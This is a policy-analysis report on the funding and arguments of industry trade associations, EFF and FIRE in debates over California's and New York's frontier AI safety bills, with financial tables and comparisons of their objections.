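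After the midterm elections, the Chamber called on the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, to set AI safety standards, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Much of the industry had also shifted its public position by then. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged to slow development, and leading AI executives had signed a safety accord with President Trump, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Chamber's position would be a large change if it accepted state laws alongside federal standards. If the federal standards replaced state laws, its partners would get the single set of rules that several of them had wanted for years.

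### NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet

NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet are also trade associations that technology companies pay to join, and all three publish their members' names. Amazon, Google and Meta have each belonged to both NetChoice and CCIA. When these groups sign a joint letter, as NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber did on RAISE, readers may see several separate opponents even though some of the same companies fund them all.

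The groups emphasize different arguments. NetChoice, which regularly sues states over internet laws, makes the most developed free-speech argument. *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025), a letter to Hochul, argues that RAISE would compel speech by requiring developers to describe how they will "reduce the risk of critical harm", and cites the appeals court's ruling on California's children's safety law. But NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* lists the First Amendment last of five objections, and the patchwork of state laws first.

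CCIA also called for a veto, objecting mainly that developers would be liable for uses they couldn't control and would lose the legal protections they rely on when they share models publicly. It has since become a leader of the campaign for a national law that would override state ones. Its president, Matt Schruers, leads the industry side of a fight that technology companies have already lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

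CCIA and TechNet signed a joint letter complaining that SB 53's revenue threshold left out smaller developers with dangerous models, such as China's DeepSeek. That argument fits badly with the Chamber's concern for startups. Widening the bill would have put more duties on the smaller rivals of the associations' largest members. But Newsom's expert group had made the same point, so the associations could have raised it without a selfish motive.

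An association can oppose a bill that some of its members accept, because members rarely feel equally strongly. A developer that already publishes a safety policy may not mind a law that requires one, while a member that builds products on other companies' models may fear liability for changing them. If the second company cares more, the association may take its side while the first says nothing. Associations often compromise by registering a position of "oppose unless amended", which both members who want the bill defeated and members who only want a longer deadline can support. A company can also tell the press that it accepts a law while its association bargains for weaker penalties.

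An association may avoid a subject when its members are too divided on it. The Internet Association lost influence partly because it didn't work on antitrust, the industry's most troubling issue at the time, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). So an association's position is reasonable evidence of what its most active members want, but not of what every member wants. A company's own letters and lobbying reports are better evidence of its views than its membership is.

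### The "center-left" label

The Chamber openly calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition", and O'Boyle's first letter on SB 1047 introduced it to the committee as "a tech industry association". Legislators who read the letter knew that it came from the industry, though it didn't name the companies.

The "center-left" label was controversial from the start. The Washington Times (2021) put it in quotation marks and reported that critics on the left and right saw the group as a new guise for industry lobbying. Among congressional Democrats, Senator Amy Klobuchar said the group was really a chamber of commerce for tech companies, while Representative Ami Bera welcomed it as a partner in making technology policy.

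Press descriptions of the Chamber of Progress vary in how much they reveal about who funds it. Bloomberg Government called it a "tech trade group" in August 2025 and named four of its members. Two months later, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) described it as an advocacy group "backed by Big Tech companies". Axios called it a "tech advocacy coalition" when reporting on the SB 1047 veto letter, and Dille's headline in November 2026 used "tech policy coalition". Both of these phrases are accurate, but neither shows that the group has corporate backers.

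Committee analyses give even less information, because they print only each group's name. A legislator can tell what kind of group is objecting from the name "Computer and Communications Industry Association," but not from "Chamber of Progress."

The label is partly accurate about the Chamber's politics. The Chamber has supported voting-rights bills and higher corporate taxes. But in October 2025 it asked the Trump administration to intervene on the side of AI companies in copyright lawsuits, some of them against its own partners. In California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature, the label probably helps most by making opposition to a Democrat's bill look like a disagreement among allies. Nobody has measured whether the label changed any votes on SB 1047, SB 53 or RAISE.

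## The Electronic Frontier Foundation

EFF's accounts give little support to the idea that technology companies bought its criticism of SB 1047. Direct gifts from companies made up less than 1% of EFF's income in the year it wrote to legislators about the bill, and none of the companies it thanked in its 2025 annual report develops frontier models. The main gap in the evidence is individual donors, many of whom may work in the industry and whose names EFF keeps private.

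### Where the money comes from

In its tax return for the year to June 2025, EFF (2026) reported revenue of $21,592,581 and expenses of $25,771,066. The revenue included $4.3 million in membership dues, $15.2 million in other gifts, $1.4 million in investment income and $0.5 million from court settlements. The form doesn't show how much of the gift money came from individuals and how much came from foundations or companies.

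EFF's *Annual Report* for 2024 does separate them. It also covers July 2023 to June 2024, the more relevant year because EFF wrote its SB 1047 letter in March 2024.

| Source, year to June 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bequests | $11.7 million | 35% |
| Other gifts from individuals | $7.4 million | 22% |
| Court-directed settlement money | $6.1 million | 18% |
| Investments | $4.9 million | 15% |
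| Individuals giving through foundations | $1.1 million | 3% |
| Foundation grants | $0.8 million | 2% |
| Company gifts directed by employees or customers | $0.7 million | 2% |
| Other company gifts | $0.2 million | 0.7% |
| Events, donated services and other | $0.2 million | 0.6% |
| Total | $33.2 million | 100% |

EFF calls itself member-supported, but gifts under $1,000 brought in only 12% of its income in the year covered by its *Financial Statements* (2025). Bequests were the largest source. The statements report that a single bequest made up 29% of revenue and a single court award 20%, and that no other donor gave more than 10%. Bequests are among the safest money a charity can get, since the donor can't ask for anything afterwards or threaten to stop giving.

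These windfalls also reduce every other source's share of the total. Without the bequests, court awards, investments and minor items, about $10.3 million remains. Companies supplied 9% of that, mostly through programs that match employees' donations or let customers choose a charity. Other company gifts made up about 2% of the $10.3 million.

The five-year figures in EFF's Schedule A are consistent with this. On that form, a charity reports how much its donors gave above a per-donor cap. EFF's cap was about $2.2 million, and donors gave a combined $12.3 million above it, out of $110.1 million in total support. No donor subject to the cap can therefore have given more than about $14.5 million, or 13% of the total. Large bequests in the years to June 2023 and June 2024 probably explain most of the excess.

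EFF could also afford to lose a company donor. It ended June 2025 with net assets of $56.1 million, enough for about two years of spending. It ran a $4.2 million deficit that year, partly because court awards fell by $5.6 million and staff costs rose by $3.5 million. But the deficit on its tax return excludes unrealized investment gains, and with those included, net assets fell by only $1 million.

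### Court-directed settlement money

The court awards come from a doctrine called *cy pres*, or "as near as possible". When a company settles a class action and paying every class member is impractical, a court can give money to organizations whose work serves the members' interests. The lawyers usually propose the recipients, and the judge approves them.

In the year of the SB 1047 letter, nearly all of this award money came from a case against the bank Wells Fargo. The rest came from cases involving a restaurant chain, a health insurer and an e-commerce company. None of the four develops frontier models. Over five years, such awards brought EFF $8.8 million, about 8% of its support, but the yearly amount ranged from $0.3 million to $6.1 million, so EFF can't count on them. EFF doesn't name the cases in its tax return.

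A defendant has less control over a *cy pres* award than over a donation, because it has to pay somebody and the judge makes the final decision. It may still influence who gets the money, which matters for the Google settlement discussed below.

### Named funders and rules for donors

EFF's *2025 Annual Report* thanks four foundations: the Ford Foundation, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Kaphan Foundation and the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web. It also thanks four companies: Fastly, which speeds up the delivery of websites; DuckDuckGo, which runs a search engine; Corellium, which makes virtual phones for security testing; and No Starch Press, which publishes technical books. The 2024 report names the same eight, plus the Open Society Foundations and Craig Newmark Philanthropies.

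Some of this money still comes from technology. Shel Kaphan was Amazon's first employee, and Craig Newmark founded Craigslist. Filecoin is a cryptocurrency for paying people to store files.

EFF's *Corporate Giving and Sponsorships* (2026) lists sponsors including small security and privacy companies and two law firms, Wilson Sonsini and Keker, Van Nest & Peters. Wilson Sonsini has also represented Google and Chamber of Progress. On a separate page, EFF also thanks SerpApi, which sells automated access to search results and so has a stake in the law on collecting data from websites.

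In return, sponsors get public thanks, discounted memberships for their employees, invitations to events, and presentations by EFF's program staff. The terms don't give sponsors any say over policy, but the presentations put them in contact with the people who work on EFF's positions. Under its donor policy, EFF otherwise tries to keep those people away from fundraising.

Under that policy, EFF doesn't let donors "set or influence our agenda or our positions". It prefers gifts to its general fund. Donors may sometimes earmark money for a project but can't tell EFF how to carry it out. Program staff don't have to raise money for their own projects or salaries, and the executive director makes the final decision on which gifts to accept. These rules address the most obvious ways a donor could apply pressure, but outsiders can't check whether EFF follows them, especially since it keeps rejected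 offers confidential.

In August 2025, EFF (2025) wrote that it "won't take money from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, or Tesla". Four of those six develop advanced AI models, but the list leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The statement came 17 months after the SB 1047 letter, so it doesn't show what EFF's practice was in March 2024. In the same post, EFF invites companies to match their employees' donations but doesn't say whether it would turn down a match from a listed company such as Google.

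### The letter on SB 1047

Hayley Tsukayama, who works on state legislation for EFF, signed the letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. EFF registered "support if amended", but EFF's *S.B. 1047* (2024) mostly criticizes the version of the bill that Wiener had amended that same day.

Tsukayama's first complaint was that key terms were vague. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model engaging in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" without a user's request, but the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". Its list of dangerous capabilities ended with other threats of "comparable severity". She asked who would decide which threats were comparable, and by what measure. She argued that if few people understood the rules, only the richest companies would be able to comply.

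She also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong. The bill gave them 30 days to correct errors made in good faith, but she thought some problems would take longer to appear. She quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on phishing to show why a developer can't foresee every misuse. They argued that a phishing email looks like any other email and the harmful part is the web page or attachment it leads to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all.

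The example works well for phishing but less well for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A request for help building a biological weapon is easier to recognize than a request for an email with a deadline in it, so a developer may be able to block requests for weapons help without blocking much legitimate use.

Tsukayama objected on privacy grounds to the bill's rules for companies that operate large computing clusters. The bill required them to collect identifying information about customers, keep records for seven years, provide them to the state on request, and have a way to shut down a model. She warned that the bill didn't make clear how officials could demand records or a shutdown, which could give the government control over models that people were using lawfully.

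Tsukayama wanted the bill to focus on CalCompute instead. She wanted the state to give the public computing cluster enough money that it wouldn't depend, "through contracts or other secretive agreements", on the companies it was meant to compete with. She also asked for continuing public input to guard against industry capture, in which the regulated companies take control.

| Point in EFF's letter | Compared with industry's case |
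|---|---|
| Definitions are vague | Match: Chamber of Progress made the same complaint |
| Developers face criminal penalties for wrong predictions | Match: the Chamber attacked the threat of perjury charges |
| Developers can't control what users do | Match: the Chamber wanted the law to target misuse |
| Only the richest companies could comply | Match: the Chamber said the bill would entrench incumbents |
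| Cluster operators must identify customers and keep records | Partial match: cloud companies would have borne the duty, but EFF's concern was customers' privacy |
| Officials might order shutdowns of lawful models | Partial match: developers would also fear this, though EFF's concern was government power |
| Catastrophic risks distract from present harms | Partial match: the Chamber's coalition later called those risks "theoretical", but rules on present harms could affect more companies |
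| Assessing risk "should be standard" | Mild conflict: EFF accepted a duty that the Chamber thought impossible to meet before training |
| CalCompute should be free of company control | Conflict: the Chamber also praised CalCompute, but EFF wanted it to compete with large companies |
| The bill should guard against industry capture | Conflict |

The overlap is large. EFF's amendment would have removed most of the safety duties, which was the main thing the companies wanted. The points of conflict would have hurt developers much less, at least in the short run. A company that wanted SB 1047 to fail would have been happy with this letter, even with its warning about capture.

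Chamber of Progress had sent its own letter two weeks earlier, but the wording of EFF's letter doesn't suggest that EFF borrowed from it. The two groups make some of the same arguments in different language, and EFF credits the argument about misuse to Narayanan and Kapoor. There is no public record of a company asking EFF to write any part of its letter.

### *Bernstein* and older commitments

EFF argued that computer code is speech long before anyone proposed a frontier AI bill. In 1995 it backed a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program. Federal export rules treated such software as a munition, so he needed a license to put the source code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal judge held in 1996 that source code was protected speech. Three years later an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were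 an unlawful prior restraint. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court ruled.

*Bernstein* shows that EFF's distrust of government control over software didn't begin with money from AI companies. But software companies also wanted looser export rules in the 1990s, so the case isn't an example of EFF opposing the technology industry.

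*Bernstein* is also less relevant to SB 1047 than it first appears, because EFF's letter made no First Amendment argument. The closest it came was a warning about officials shutting down lawful models. The case would be better evidence about a group that had called the bill censorship. Even then it would be an imperfect fit, because the appeals panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and people can't read model weights that way.

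Other parts of EFF's work match the letter more closely. Since 2009 it has run a project that teaches people to keep their data away from the government, so it would likely object to seven years of customer records regardless of who its donors were.

The argument about misuse that EFF made for AI developers is also almost the same as one it had made in February 2024, a month before the letter, to protect an individual from a company. Mike Damm, a computer scientist, ran a free gateway to the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network that spreads files across many computers. The software company JetBrains claimed that he could be liable because people could use the gateway to find keys to its products. EFF replied that Damm didn't control what people did with the network.

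The Damm case is also a better place to look for donor influence than SB 1047, because an EFF funder had a clearer interest in it than any known EFF funder had in the bill. The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web funds EFF, and Filecoin and IPFS came from the same developer, Protocol Labs. But the foundation may have chosen EFF because EFF has long defended people who run neutral infrastructure, which would be donor selection rather than influence.

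### Where EFF opposes technology companies

EFF has often worked against the interests of large technology companies. It campaigned for almost five years against a tool that let police request footage from users of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. Ring announced in 2024 that it would drop the tool. EFF also pushed Ring to add end-to-end encryption. Since 2014, EFF has given away Privacy Badger, a browser add-on that blocks advertising trackers and now opts users out of Google's "Privacy Sandbox" by default.

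EFF filed a brief supporting a watchdog group that X, Elon Musk's social network, had sued. The court dismissed the suit in 2024. In 2025, EFF sued Musk and two federal bodies over access to government workers' personal data. Musk also founded xAI, but the second case was about his role in government, so it's weaker evidence of how EFF treats AI companies. EFF has also supported laws that give people a right to repair their devices, which many manufacturers opposed.

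On other issues, EFF and the companies are usually allies. EFF filed a brief in the *NetChoice* cases and called it a victory when the Supreme Court recognized in 2024 that platforms have a First Amendment right to decide what speech to carry. It fought the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that NetChoice also opposed. It also defends Section 230, the law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

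EFF tends to oppose companies when they collect data or restrict what customers can do, and to side with them when a law would make them responsible for their users' speech or conduct. SB 1047 raised the second kind of issue. The Ring campaign shows that EFF will fight a large company, but it is weak evidence of whether EFF would have supported new liability for developers. A reader who knew only EFF's record on Section 230 could have predicted much of its letter.

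### The case against EFF

The journalist Yasha Levine made the best-known attack on EFF in the Baffler article *All EFF'd Up*. According to an interview page for the radio show This Is Hell!, Levine argued that EFF takes a principled stand on surveillance only when the government is involved and "completely recedes from view" when companies spy. Zona-M's *Of AstroTurfing, and one-sided Electronic Frontiers around Privacy* (2019) summarizes the article as calling EFF a corporate front group. It also reports that the Slate reporter April Glaser publicly asked EFF and other watchdogs to protect people from Silicon Valley's surveillance, and that EFF didn't respond.

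EFF did receive money tied to Google. In 2011, it got $1 million from the settlement of a class action over Google Buzz, a social network that had exposed users' contacts. That was about 17% of its revenue, according to an article republished by Fortune China, and EFF didn't have to report it as a corporate donation. Fortune's *Google and Facebook's new tactic in the tech wars* (2012) counted EFF among the recipients that reliably sided with the tech sector. *The story of how the Electronic Frontiers Foundation became so EFF'd up*, apparently a repost of Levine's article, says the foundation of Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave EFF at least $1.2 million.

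The proposed list of recipients in the Buzz case also drew an objection from EPIC (2011), a privacy group whose complaint to federal regulators had led to action against Google. Although a defendant might well prefer that its money go to friendlier groups than the one that reported it, EPIC wanted a share itself, and the lawyers' list was broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2011), which thought the process open to abuse, noted that the American Civil Liberties Union also got $1 million and that a local YMCA got $300,000.

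A writer at the Technology Liberation Front, a blog critical of internet regulation, drew the opposite conclusion from the same payment. The writer argued that groups such as EFF had profited from the settlement while supporting new privacy rules, and that such awards might encourage them to seek more regulation. Both critics interpreted the payment to fit a view of EFF they already held, and it can't be evidence both that EFF was too soft on Google and that it was too eager to regulate the company.

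EFF's conduct soon after the payment doesn't suggest that the money bought its silence. Early in 2012 it criticized Google for getting around privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, as Techdirt reported in *EFF Condemns Google For Circumventing Safari Privacy Protections*. Levine's claim that EFF disappears when companies do the spying was too strong. By the time his article appeared in 2018, EFF had also been distributing Privacy Badger for four years.

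EFF's executive director, Cindy Cohn, wrote to a mailing list in March 2018 that the group was "uncompromising" and would "never play favorites" among big companies. In its 2025 post on company donors, EFF joked that if it were a front for Big Tech, "we'd drive nicer cars". Neither reply answers the more serious part of the criticism. In the reposted text, the writer says the explanation for EFF's silence about Facebook "goes deeper" than donations, and blames a view, common across the internet industry, that the state is the main threat to users and companies are a lesser one.

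That is a claim about shared belief, so citing a donor policy can't rebut it. It also fits the SB 1047 letter fairly well. Tsukayama worried about what the Frontier Model Division and the police might do with customer records, but not about what the cloud companies might do with them. But she also warned that only large companies might be able to enter the market and that the industry might capture the regulator. EFF also asked for a public computing cluster that the state would pay for, which it wouldn't have done if it saw the state as the only threat.

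By March 2024, nearly 13 years had also passed since Google's Buzz payment, and EFF's income had grown several times over. Critics who say money explains the letter would need to identify a more recent donor.

### What individual donors might change

That donor could be a person, because EFF's ban on money from Google doesn't cover Google's founders or employees. EFF says in its donor policy that it expects gifts of stock from founders, investors and early employees of startups, and EFF (2026) invites gifts through donor-advised funds, which hide the original donor. EFF also avoids screening donors and tries to keep little information about them, so it may not always know where they work. As a privacy group, it has a principled reason for this, and it says opponents have tried to get its donor records to intimidate supporters.

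The annual report does show how much EFF received in large gifts from living donors. In the year to June 2024, individuals gave $952,400 in gifts of more than $50,000, excluding bequests, so there were at most 19 such gifts. Individuals giving through foundations gave another $789,300 in gifts of that size, or at most 15 gifts. Even if AI executives had made all these gifts, they would have supplied about 5% of EFF's income. That is enough to fund several staff, but EFF could have covered the loss of these gifts from its reserves.

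Smaller gifts from people who work in technology may add up to more. EFF's supporters include many technologists, and a good number of donors seem to work for companies with matching programs, since companies gave $658,300 at the direction of employees and customers. If most of these supporters disliked a bill, EFF's staff might hesitate to support it even if nobody made demands, as the staff of any membership group would. But they may just as well have joined because they already shared EFF's views, and technologists were divided over SB 1047.

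Gifts of stock raise a separate problem because they could give EFF a financial interest in an AI company. EFF's policy is to sell donated assets quickly, generally within three business days of the first reasonable chance to do so on a public exchange. But shares in a private company may not trade publicly for years, and the policy allows EFF to hold them until it can sell. EFF's June 2025 balance sheet appears to list only publicly traded investments, so it probably held no significant stake in a private AI company then.

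Donated services are harder to assess because EFF's tax return doesn't identify the providers. They rose from about $67,000 in the year to June 2024 to almost $1.5 million the next year, far more than companies' own gifts in the earlier year. Law firms are the most likely source, since EFF brought several large cases against the federal government in 2025. Some firms that help EFF may also represent AI developers. The increase came too late to explain the March 2024 letter, but it would be relevant to anything EFF has said about frontier AI bills since then.

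## The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression

FIRE takes money from libertarian and conservative foundations, including the network of groups built by the industrialist Charles Koch, and it has argued against many AI laws. But its main public statements on AI don't mention SB 1047, SB 53 or RAISE, and it is on neither committee's list of opponents. No AI company is known to fund it, but FIRE keeps nearly all its donors' names private, so a gift from an AI company or investor could go unnoticed.

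### Revenue and known donors

FIRE publishes less about its income than EFF does. Its web page *Annual Reports and Financial Disclosures* links to annual reports, audits and tax returns but has no donor list. EFF's annual report separates income from individuals, foundations and companies, while FIRE's audited accounts combine them on one line, "contributions and grants". The 2025 figures below come from Impala's *Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression Inc*, and the rest come from ProPublica's *Foundation For Individual Rights And Expression Inc*.

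| Year to June | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $10.9 million | $8.7 million | $17.4 million |
| 2020 | $13.7 million | $9.5 million | $21.3 million |
| 2021 | $16.1 million | $10.5 million | $29.2 million |
| 2022 | $37.1 million | $22.3 million | $41.9 million |
| 2023 | $35.9 million | $34.2 million | $45.2 million |
| 2024 | $33.4 million | $28.0 million | $53.2 million |
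| 2025 | $40.0 million | $29.7 million | $64.5 million |

Gifts and grants made up more than 96% of FIRE's revenue each year from 2020 to 2024. FIRE says it has more than 10,000 donors. In its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), it thanks one of them by name, the legal scholar Arthur Hellman, who pays for its summer legal fellows.

The other donors' names come mostly from the funders' records. InfluenceWatch, a database run by the conservative Capital Research Center, found three large grants in foundations' tax returns. Siviq, which republishes data from returns, shows two grants from DonorsTrust in 2022, one under FIRE's old name and one under its new name. Granted AI's *Sarah Scaife Foundation Inc* lists a 2023 grant from that conservative foundation. The largest figure, for the Koch network, is second-hand. A funder's calendar year overlaps two of FIRE's fiscal years, so the last column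 gives a range where the choice of year matters.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Share of FIRE's revenue for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Templeton Foundation | 2016 | $2.5 million | 23–39% |
| J. P. Humphreys Foundation | 2019 | $1.15 million | 8–11% |
| Charles Koch Foundation | 2019 | $1 million | 7–9% |
| Koch network (reported) | 2022 | $5.8 million | 16% |
| DonorsTrust | 2022 | $249,950 | 0.7% |
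| Sarah Scaife Foundation | 2023 | $400,000 | 1% |

The Koch, Scaife and DonorsTrust grants from 2022 and 2023 total about $6.5 million. FIRE's revenue for the two years to June 2023 was $73 million, so these grants show the source of only about 9% of it. We don't know who originally gave the DonorsTrust money, because DonorsTrust doesn't name the donors whose money it passes on.

The Center for Media and Democracy, a liberal watchdog group, has also reported past gifts to FIRE from the Bradley, Adolph Coors and Diana Davis Spencer foundations, according to Assigned Media's *Can a Group Allied With the Right Defend the 1st Amendment*. The article doesn't give the amounts. By the center's count, Bradley and a donor-advised fund aligned with it gave $86.4 million to right-wing groups and universities in 2022, but that total doesn't show how much, if any, went to FIRE.

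InfluenceWatch's profile of FIRE mentions no gifts from the Knight Foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies or #StartSmall, the giving fund of Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. The profile dates from about July 2022, so it would not include later gifts. A #StartSmall grant would be the most interesting of the three because the money was made in technology. Dorsey has published a spreadsheet of the fund's grants, so a claim about such a grant is easy to check.

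### Checking the $5.8 million

Assigned Media, a news site that covers transgender issues, says the Koch organization gave FIRE $5.8 million in 2022, citing the Center for Media and Democracy. The main grantmaker was probably Stand Together Trust, a charity in the Koch network whose directors include Charles Koch's son Chase. It published a series of articles celebrating FIRE's expansion that year and identified itself as a supporter.

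The reported $5.8 million is plausible. According to ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*, the trust spent $124 million in 2022 and employed a director for "free speech & peace", so a grant of this size to a free-speech group would fit its budget and interests. But ProPublica's summary gives only totals, so the amount remains unconfirmed until someone checks Schedule I of the trust's 2022 return.

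The evidence for the earlier $1 million grant is stronger. InfluenceWatch cites the Charles Koch Foundation's 2019 tax return, and ProPublica has what appears to be the same return, which lists $1 million to FIRE for "general operating support".

DonorsTrust's 2022 return lists a $100,000 grant to Stand Together "for its FIRE project". If that refers to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, some of the money the foundation received through the Koch network originally came from another donor. The entry could also refer to an unrelated project with the same name.

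FIRE is Koch-funded, but that label can suggest more dependence than its finances justify. Its revenue rose by $21 million between fiscal years 2021 and 2022. If the whole $5.8 million in Koch money arrived before the end of June 2022, it would account for 28% of the increase. Koch gifts in late 2021, or pledges that FIRE counted before receiving the cash, could raise that share. Other donors probably supplied most of the new money, and we don't know who they were.

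### Outside money for FIRE's AI work

FIRE's best-documented tie to the AI industry is a program through which it awards grants. In May 2025, FIRE and the Cosmos Institute, a charity that promotes a philosophical approach to building AI, announced $1 million in grants for open-source projects that help people question and debate ideas (FIRE, 2025). Most grants were to be between $1,000 and $10,000, and recipients had 90 days to build a working prototype. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* shows that the program continued into a later round.

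The $1 million combined cash with computing credits from Prime Intellect, a company that runs a platform for decentralized AI development. The credits are an AI company's contribution to a FIRE program, but they were for the grant recipients, so FIRE couldn't spend them on lawyers or lobbying. Neither partner's announcement gives the split between cash and credits or FIRE's share of the cost. *Cosmos Grants Are Back* describes the Cosmos Institute as funded by philanthropic donations and FIRE as a partner in "support and funding" for these grants, which suggests that FIRE contributed money.

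Cosmos has its own links to the industry. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was one of its founding fellows, according to TechCrunch's *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark* (2024). Founding member Johnathan Bi explains in *Introducing Cosmos* that a sister organization, Cosmos Holdings, incubates and invests in startups. Clark's fellowship isn't evidence that Anthropic paid Cosmos, let alone FIRE. If Anthropic did have influence over FIRE, it would have pushed FIRE towards supporting SB 53, which the company endorsed.

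The timing also counts against the program as an explanation for FIRE's views, because FIRE published its main statement on AI bills about four months before the launch. The partnership might still make FIRE slower to criticize open-source developers in future.

A gift from an AI executive or investor would be much harder to find, because FIRE wouldn't have to name the donor. InfluenceWatch says businesses are among FIRE's donors but doesn't identify any. This secrecy is consistent with FIRE's Buckeye brief, which supports donor privacy, but it leaves a gap in the evidence.

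### What the Koch network wants on AI

The Koch network has campaigned on AI policy in its own name. In January 2026 its main advocacy group, Americans for Prosperity, organized a letter asking Congress to temporarily block certain state AI laws while it wrote a national framework. Alliance for the Future, one of the signers, confirms in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that Americans for Prosperity led the effort.

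Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) makes an economic argument and doesn't mention the First Amendment. The signers warned that a patchwork of state rules would raise compliance costs, favor large companies over startups and weaken the United States against its rivals. They also said that existing laws would still apply in the meantime and that they weren't asking Congress to leave AI unregulated.

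FIRE did not sign the January letter, but more than 40 other groups did, including many nonprofits. Two of the signers, the LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America, belong to the Koch network. The trade associations NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association also signed. In March, LIBRE and NetChoice both signed another coalition letter, about the White House's AI framework, published by Independent Women (2026).

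The Koch network and the technology companies are allies on this issue for different reasons. Google would have to write reports and could face fines under SB 53, but a libertarian foundation wouldn't. Koch's industrial company mainly refines oil and makes chemicals, paper products and electronic components. One of its businesses, Molex, sells parts for data centers, but neither SB 53 nor RAISE regulates parts suppliers.

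If legislators raised a bill's revenue threshold to exempt a particular company, that company might stop caring about the bill, but a foundation that objects to any state supervision of AI would still oppose it. A company may also come to favor a law that burdens its rivals more than itself, as Anthropic may have done with SB 53, while a libertarian funder has no such reason to switch.

Koch funders and the AI industry can both put pressure on groups they fund. But FIRE's Koch grants are not evidence that it receives AI industry money, so it is wrong to call the group "industry-funded" because of them.

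### FIRE's statements on AI bills

FIRE treats AI as a tool for expression, like a printing press or a camera. In a statement for the 2025 legislative sessions, FIRE argued that laws against fraud, forgery, defamation and discrimination already cover most of the harms legislators worry about. It said liability belongs to the person who breaks the law, not to the tool they used. It opposed mandatory watermarks and disclaimers as compelled speech, and also opposed restrictions on election deepfakes.

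The part closest to the frontier AI bills concerned TRAIGA, the Texas bill. The draft FIRE was reading would have made developers, distributors and users of AI systems liable for risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment that results from an automated decision. It also required developers to publish regular risk reports. FIRE made two objections:

- Developers would weaken their models to avoid any answer that someone might call discriminatory. FIRE compared this to campus anti-discrimination rules, which it says administrators have often stretched to punish lawful speech.
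- The risk reports would raise First Amendment concerns when they covered a model's "expressive output" or its use in protected expression. FIRE pointed to a 2024 ruling that a similar reporting duty for social media platforms was probably unconstitutional.

Texas later enacted a much narrower law, so these objections show what FIRE thought of the draft, not of the statute. FIRE also complained of the draft's "steep compliance costs", its only objection that resembled a trade association's.

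A year later, FIRE's John Coleman submitted written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (2026), to a committee of Kentucky's legislature. He said four kinds of law threaten free speech: limits on who may use an AI system or what a chatbot may say, bans on using AI to produce protected expression, identity checks, and mandatory labels or warnings. He also asked legislators to revise two sections of a 2025 Kentucky law, SB 4, because they imposed "disclosure and assessment requirements tied to expressive uses of AI tools". He accepted that AI raises new questions but said that narrow amendments to existing law were better than broad new regulatory systems.

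By the spring of 2026, FIRE was concentrating on chatbots. In RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), Coleman attacked the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would require age checks and repeated disclaimers, limit what chatbots may encourage, and set penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. He thought someone in an abusive relationship might not ask a chatbot for help if they had to prove their identity first. He criticized proposals in Minnesota, Florida and Washington on similar grounds.

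Coleman, FIRE's lawyer, also differed from the Koch network's Americans for Prosperity, which argued for federal rules by presenting uniformity as a benefit in itself. He granted that a single national standard would suit the industry, but wrote that "consistency isn't the same as constitutionality." If Congress copied the states' restrictions on speech, it would only spread the problem. FIRE might still welcome a federal law that blocked state laws without restricting speech.

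FIRE has also had some success opposing state bills. Its annual report says Virginia's governor vetoed a bill requiring disclaimers on AI-generated images of candidates after FIRE campaigned against it. Colorado's governor cited the group when he vetoed a bill that would have forced social media platforms to ban certain users. Neither bill regulated frontier models.

### Whether the arguments reach SB 53 and RAISE

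Some of FIRE's arguments would apply to frontier AI bills, though FIRE didn't apply them to SB 1047, SB 53 or RAISE in the statement, the testimony or the article. The comparison below is therefore an inference from those arguments.

| FIRE's argument | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the person who misuses a tool, not its developer | Applies: developers faced penalties when harm followed a violation | Mostly doesn't apply: the main duties are to publish and report |
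| Mandatory risk reports compel speech | Applies to the required safety protocols | Applies to the published frameworks and risk summaries |
| Fear of liability makes developers restrict lawful output | Applies | Applies weakly: developers set their own risk thresholds |
| Identity checks threaten anonymity | Applies in part: computing clusters had to identify customers | Doesn't apply |
| Mandatory labels and disclaimers compel speech | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

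Of FIRE's objections, the one to risk reports matters most for SB 53. But FIRE limited it to reports about expressive output or protected expression, and whether a report on catastrophic risk qualifies is debatable. A developer that describes how it tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid is reporting on something the model does. But if the test is for instructions on making a biological weapon, the dangerous output is text, which a lawyer could call expressive. FIRE could take either side without contradicting its 2025 statement.

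Other parts of SB 53 give FIRE less to object to. The incident reports that companies send to the state mostly contain facts. The law also stops employers from punishing employees who report dangers, which arguably helps free speech.

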